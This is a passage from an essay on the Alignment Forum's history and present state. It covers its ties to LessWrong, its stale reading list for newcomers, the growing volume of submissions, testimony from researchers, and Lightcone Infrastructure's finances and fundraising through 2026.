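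In a 2024 appeal for donations, Habryka wrote that the team also wanted newcomers to be able to learn the field's main ideas online. In 2017, people could learn them only by talking to a few core researchers, mostly around MIRI and Paul Christiano. Learning them from public material took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all. Habryka thought that by 2020 many newcomers could learn them online in 20 to 30 hours. Shah wrote that year that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

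The hours are Habryka's own estimates, and 3 out of 10 is a low score. Still, the forum has a better claim to success at this aim than at its others, because newcomers can learn from its old posts even if most new research appears elsewhere. But someone has to keep telling them which posts to read.

### Must an interpretability researcher read the Sequences?

Habryka's 2023 comment was a reply in a discussion of LessWrong's norms. A user had always found it odd that everything posted on the forum automatically goes onto LessWrong too. The user thought it strange that, if LessWrong expects its writers to have read the Sequences, someone who posts on the forum about interpretability is expected to have read them too.

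The problem comes from crossposting, which ties the forum's standards to LessWrong's. This would have mattered little in 2018 if nearly every alignment researcher had already read the Sequences, LessWrong's long series of essays on rationality. By 2023, many researchers had come from machine learning, and they could want to discuss a neural network with other specialists without wanting to join a community built around those essays.

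Habryka replied that he was much more interested in interpretability research by people who had read them. He thought an understanding of probability, causality and the philosophy of science is especially useful in this research, and that scientists and machine learning researchers don't normally learn some of the skills involved.

Such skills might matter because a researcher who doesn't test an explanation and consider alternatives can publish an attractive but false account of how a model works. Suppose a researcher finds a group of neurons that becomes active whenever a model reads about Paris. The neurons might produce the model's answers about Paris, or they might only be active at the same time. To find out, the researcher has to change the neurons' activity, see whether the answers change, and consider what else could explain the result.

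However, this is an argument for having the skills, not for reading the Sequences, and Habryka acknowledged that people could learn the skills in other ways. A statistician may understand causality better than someone who has read every essay on LessWrong. Members and administrators also look at people's alignment work before promoting it or inviting them to join, so a reading requirement adds little.

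Shared reading also saves people from repeating the same arguments. In another exchange in the 2023 discussion, a user listed several posts that they thought deserved more votes, including one about making models simpler by training them on their own outputs. A reader replied that this post was bad and that its author didn't seem to understand the arguments for AI risk. The reader didn't want to keep having the same debate with people who hadn't read basic material such as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The first user accepted this and removed the post from the list.

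The basic material in this case was a technical sequence from the forum itself. An interpretability researcher could reasonably be expected to know it, and could read it much faster than the Sequences. This suggests a compromise in which forum authors need to know the alignment literature but not LessWrong's. Crossposting makes this difficult because people who comment on LessWrong will still hold authors to that site's expectations.

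Habryka wished that alignment researchers had another forum to go to, so that LessWrong would not have to relax its norms for them and would have more freedom to develop its own culture, shared assumptions and trust. This was compatible with what the user who found crossposting odd wanted, though that user's aim was to spare researchers from LessWrong's norms.

The main argument against separation, which Habryka gave in 2021, is that a separate forum would have too few active people to produce good replies. The growth of the field has weakened this argument, because a new site could now survive with a much smaller fraction of all alignment researchers. But researchers also have more places to read and write than they did in 2018, so it is unclear how many would regularly visit another.

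### What has changed since 2023

Habryka expected to make changes within months. He mentioned a new name, a broader forum that could "stand more on its own", and closing the forum so others could fill the niche. More than three years later, the forum still has the same name and address, and the LessWrong team has not opened a broader one.

Crossposting and the separate forum score also remain. For example, *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2025), a LessWrong user's collection of short notes, still linked to its forum copy in late November 2026. It had 7 points on LessWrong and 4 on the forum.

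AI companies have opened their own research sites, and the Alignment Journal offers formal review. These fill part of the forum's role, but neither gives an unaffiliated researcher a place to post an unfinished idea and argue about it the same day, so they don't remove the need for something like the forum.

The LessWrong team's largest coding projects in 2025 were a rewrite of the site's code, better moderation tools and a personalised feed for LessWrong's front page. The rewrite took about eight months of staff time and made LessWrong faster. The forum runs on the same code, so it probably benefited too, but none of the three projects was mainly for the forum.

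This is unsurprising given how few people are available. A staff member said in the comments on Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal for 2026 that often only one or two of the core team focus on LessWrong, and that the team's planning includes the possibility of putting it into maintenance mode. A donor who had given $100,000 the year before, but not this time, preferred that option. The donor thought LessWrong was great, but wanted one or two people to keep it running while the others did research or built something new. The Alignment Forum already seems to be roughly in maintenance mode.

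Lightcone has also given the forum less prominence in how it presents itself. The appeal from late 2025 listed the forum after LessWrong, the organisation's event venue and a website about AI forecasts. In November 2026, *The commons without the tragedy*, the home page of a new charitable grants platform called Lightcone Commons, introduced Lightcone as the organisation that runs LessWrong and the venue, without mentioning the forum. This is only weak evidence of the forum's priority, because a short introduction has to leave things out.

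### An old reading list

The clearest sign of neglect is the forum's FAQ, which still recommends only the three launch sequences and Ngo's later one to newcomers. One reader, new to alignment, found the FAQ in late 2021 and began with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the list. They found it a confusing introduction, though they later came to appreciate it, and didn't realise at first that there was anything else important to read.

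The reader also wanted the FAQ to include courses such as MLAB, which teaches machine learning to people who want to work on alignment. They described their experience as a single data point, but the problem is easy to understand. *Embedded Agency* explains why one research group considers its questions important, but a beginner also needs to know what the other groups are doing and which skills to learn.

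Another commenter later wrote that the section had become even more outdated. It contained nothing on interpretability, and Christiano's research had moved far beyond the method in his sequence. The commenter thought the FAQ should link to another guide instead.

Someone able to edit the FAQ agreed that it needed an update. They planned to spend more time on the forum soon, and in the meantime offered to use any replacement paragraph a reader sent, probably with light editing. The text had not changed by November 2026. It still lists Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving, among the organisations that support alignment research.

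Replacing a paragraph takes less than an hour, so a lack of money can't fully explain why the page is out of date. It seems more likely that nobody is responsible for it. The neglect is damaging because introducing people to the field is one of the things the forum did best. A newcomer who relies on this list in 2026 will learn a lot about the theory of 2018 but very little about the experiments that now make up most of the field.

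### A place between the two sites

In the 2023 discussion, one LessWrong user asked for an "alignmentforum longform scratchpad", apparently meaning a place for rough but substantial writing on alignment that didn't require membership. Neither site offered this. The user could not post directly on the forum, and was frustrated that AI posts of medium quality disappeared among everything else on LessWrong.

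The forum's submission queue does not provide this, because the administrators accept only work that meets the forum's standard and should probably reject a medium-quality post. Another commenter had seen so many poor posts lately that they were skimming more and reading less by new authors. They suggested dealing with quality in general instead, which they thought would help good posts rise whether or not those posts were on the forum.

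The difficulty has grown since then. Habryka reported that the amount of new material sent to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated writing. The moderators now use software that detects such writing, and a new interface has cut the time they spend on each batch by about 40%. In November 2025 LessWrong published 748 posts, or 25 a day. (Nearly 30% came from participants in a residency where everyone had to publish daily, so this was not a typical month.)

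LessWrong's new feed is a partial answer. It is meant to show each reader posts and comments that suit them, and could in principle find good alignment posts that everyone else missed. Habryka was dissatisfied because it showed him too many old posts and too little current discussion.

The large number of submissions also makes the forum's selection more valuable to readers. In 2018 a person could look through every new post on LessWrong and pick out the ones on alignment. That is no longer practical for someone with a research job, so a short list chosen by other researchers could save them a lot of time, but only if enough members still promote posts.

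### What researchers say they owe to it

Researchers who use LessWrong and the forum often praise them highly. One full-time alignment researcher told Lightcone Infrastructure that since 2021 they "wouldn't have made a fraction as much progress" without the two sites. The researcher valued them both as a place to publish and as a community designed for careful conversation, and was giving Lightcone their whole budget for existential-risk donations.

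In 2024, a former philosophy graduate student compared writing about AI on LessWrong with writing about it in academic philosophy. They had done both. Each academic paper took ten times as long to write as a post, then years to publish, and more years to get replies from anyone they didn't already know. On LessWrong they could post an idea and get a reply quickly. But they expected the site to matter less in future, because people could now discuss advanced AI in many other places.

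The sites have also influenced academic teaching. A mathematician who moved into AI safety described watching David Bau, a well-known professor, introduce students to interpretability with the "logit lens", which shows what a language model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Bau explained it using the LessWrong post that introduced it. A professor can evidently find a LessWrong post useful without accepting the site's whole culture.

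These comments come mostly from people explaining why they gave money, so they are weak evidence of how common such experiences are. Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, offered broader evidence in 2024. Open Philanthropy had surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and 350 in 2023 whose work on global risks it considered promising, asking what had influenced their careers. In 2023, about 40 put LessWrong among their top four influences, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, and about 125 put the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours among theirs.

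Rose thought the surveys showed that LessWrong and the forum had a large effect, and called the two sites the main public place for detailed discussion of safety research agendas. Rose also pointed out that the respondents were likely to be people these influences had helped, so the surveys probably missed most of the harm. Even if the results are accurate, the same discussions might have gone better on a different site. The survey asked about LessWrong as a whole, so it does not measure what the forum contributed.

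### Who pays for it

The forum has no published budget of its own. In an earlier appeal on Manifund, Lightcone allocated $1.4 million of a $2.7 million budget to LessWrong and related online projects. Of this, $1.3 million was for the staff who develop and moderate the sites, and only $100,000 was for hosting and software.

For a time, one funder could cover most of this. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists $2.96 million in grants over two years. LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects received $2.59 million, or about $1.3 million a year. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work.

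Open Philanthropy had not yet decided whether to keep supporting Lightcone Infrastructure when Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, decided to leave this area of funding. Lightcone says the staff who evaluated it still consider it a good use of money but cannot recommend grants because of their funders' political and reputational concerns. New AI safety programmes do not fill the gap because they fund research but not the sites where researchers discuss it.

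The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the main institution still giving to Lightcone, but for now Lightcone receives only half of what the fund's evaluators recommend. The other half repays an advance that helped Lightcone settle with the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. Lightcone therefore relies mostly on individual donors.

In 2025 it spent $3.1 million more than it earned:

| What donations paid for in 2025 | Amount |
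|---|---|
| LessWrong and other projects, including the forum | $1.7 million |
| Lighthaven, the event venue in Berkeley, after $3.2 million of revenue | $0.4 million |
| Mortgage interest on Lighthaven postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | **$3.1 million** |

Only the first row includes the forum, and that row also covers work on websites for a book and for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the future of AI. The forum's own share is probably small, since it uses LessWrong's software and few people spend much time on it.

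Lightcone needed about $2 million from donors to continue as before in 2026. Habryka expected to shut the organisation down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. He promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content, but did not expect to run the site himself on a much smaller budget. One critic argued that LessWrong costs far less to run than Lightcone spends, which is probably true if running it means only keeping the pages available. The forum's posts are in the same database, so they would probably have survived too. But without moderators and developers, nobody would have reviewed submissions or repaired the software.

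By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had raised $1,457,155, or 73% of its $2 million goal. This was only $57,155 above the level at which Habryka expected to close. The total may be higher because some donors gave through other charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also promised to add 12.5% to donations, which would bring the total to about $1.64 million if that figure does not already include it. Lightcone was still operating in November.

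A commenter on the appeal wanted Lightcone to get its money, but suggested thinking about a "Plan B" if donations from Anthropic's employees were not going to rescue it soon. The plan was to set up a good AI safety forum that Coefficient Giving was willing to fund. This reason for separation is practical and unrelated to the Sequences. Someone replied that millions of dollars were available from other sources, and that a forum built to suit one funder's political preferences would be vulnerable to the next political dispute. The objection has some force, but depending on an annual appeal that barely reaches its minimum is also risky.

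Lightcone now has another possible source of income in Lightcone Commons, which keeps 3% of the grants it distributes and had completed its first round by November 2026. At 3%, it would have to distribute about $67 million a year to bring in $2 million, before paying its own costs.

Employees of AI companies could give much more, but Habryka did not want them to provide more than about 40–50% of Lightcone's funding. He feared that donors who shared a social circle would put implicit pressure on the organisation and could all stop giving if it disagreed with them. He made an exception for Google DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considered more independent. The limit is sensible for an organisation that hosts criticism of these companies' research, but it may become harder to keep. Habryka wrote in the appeal that he would not be surprised if Anthropic's employees were trying to give away more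 than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026.
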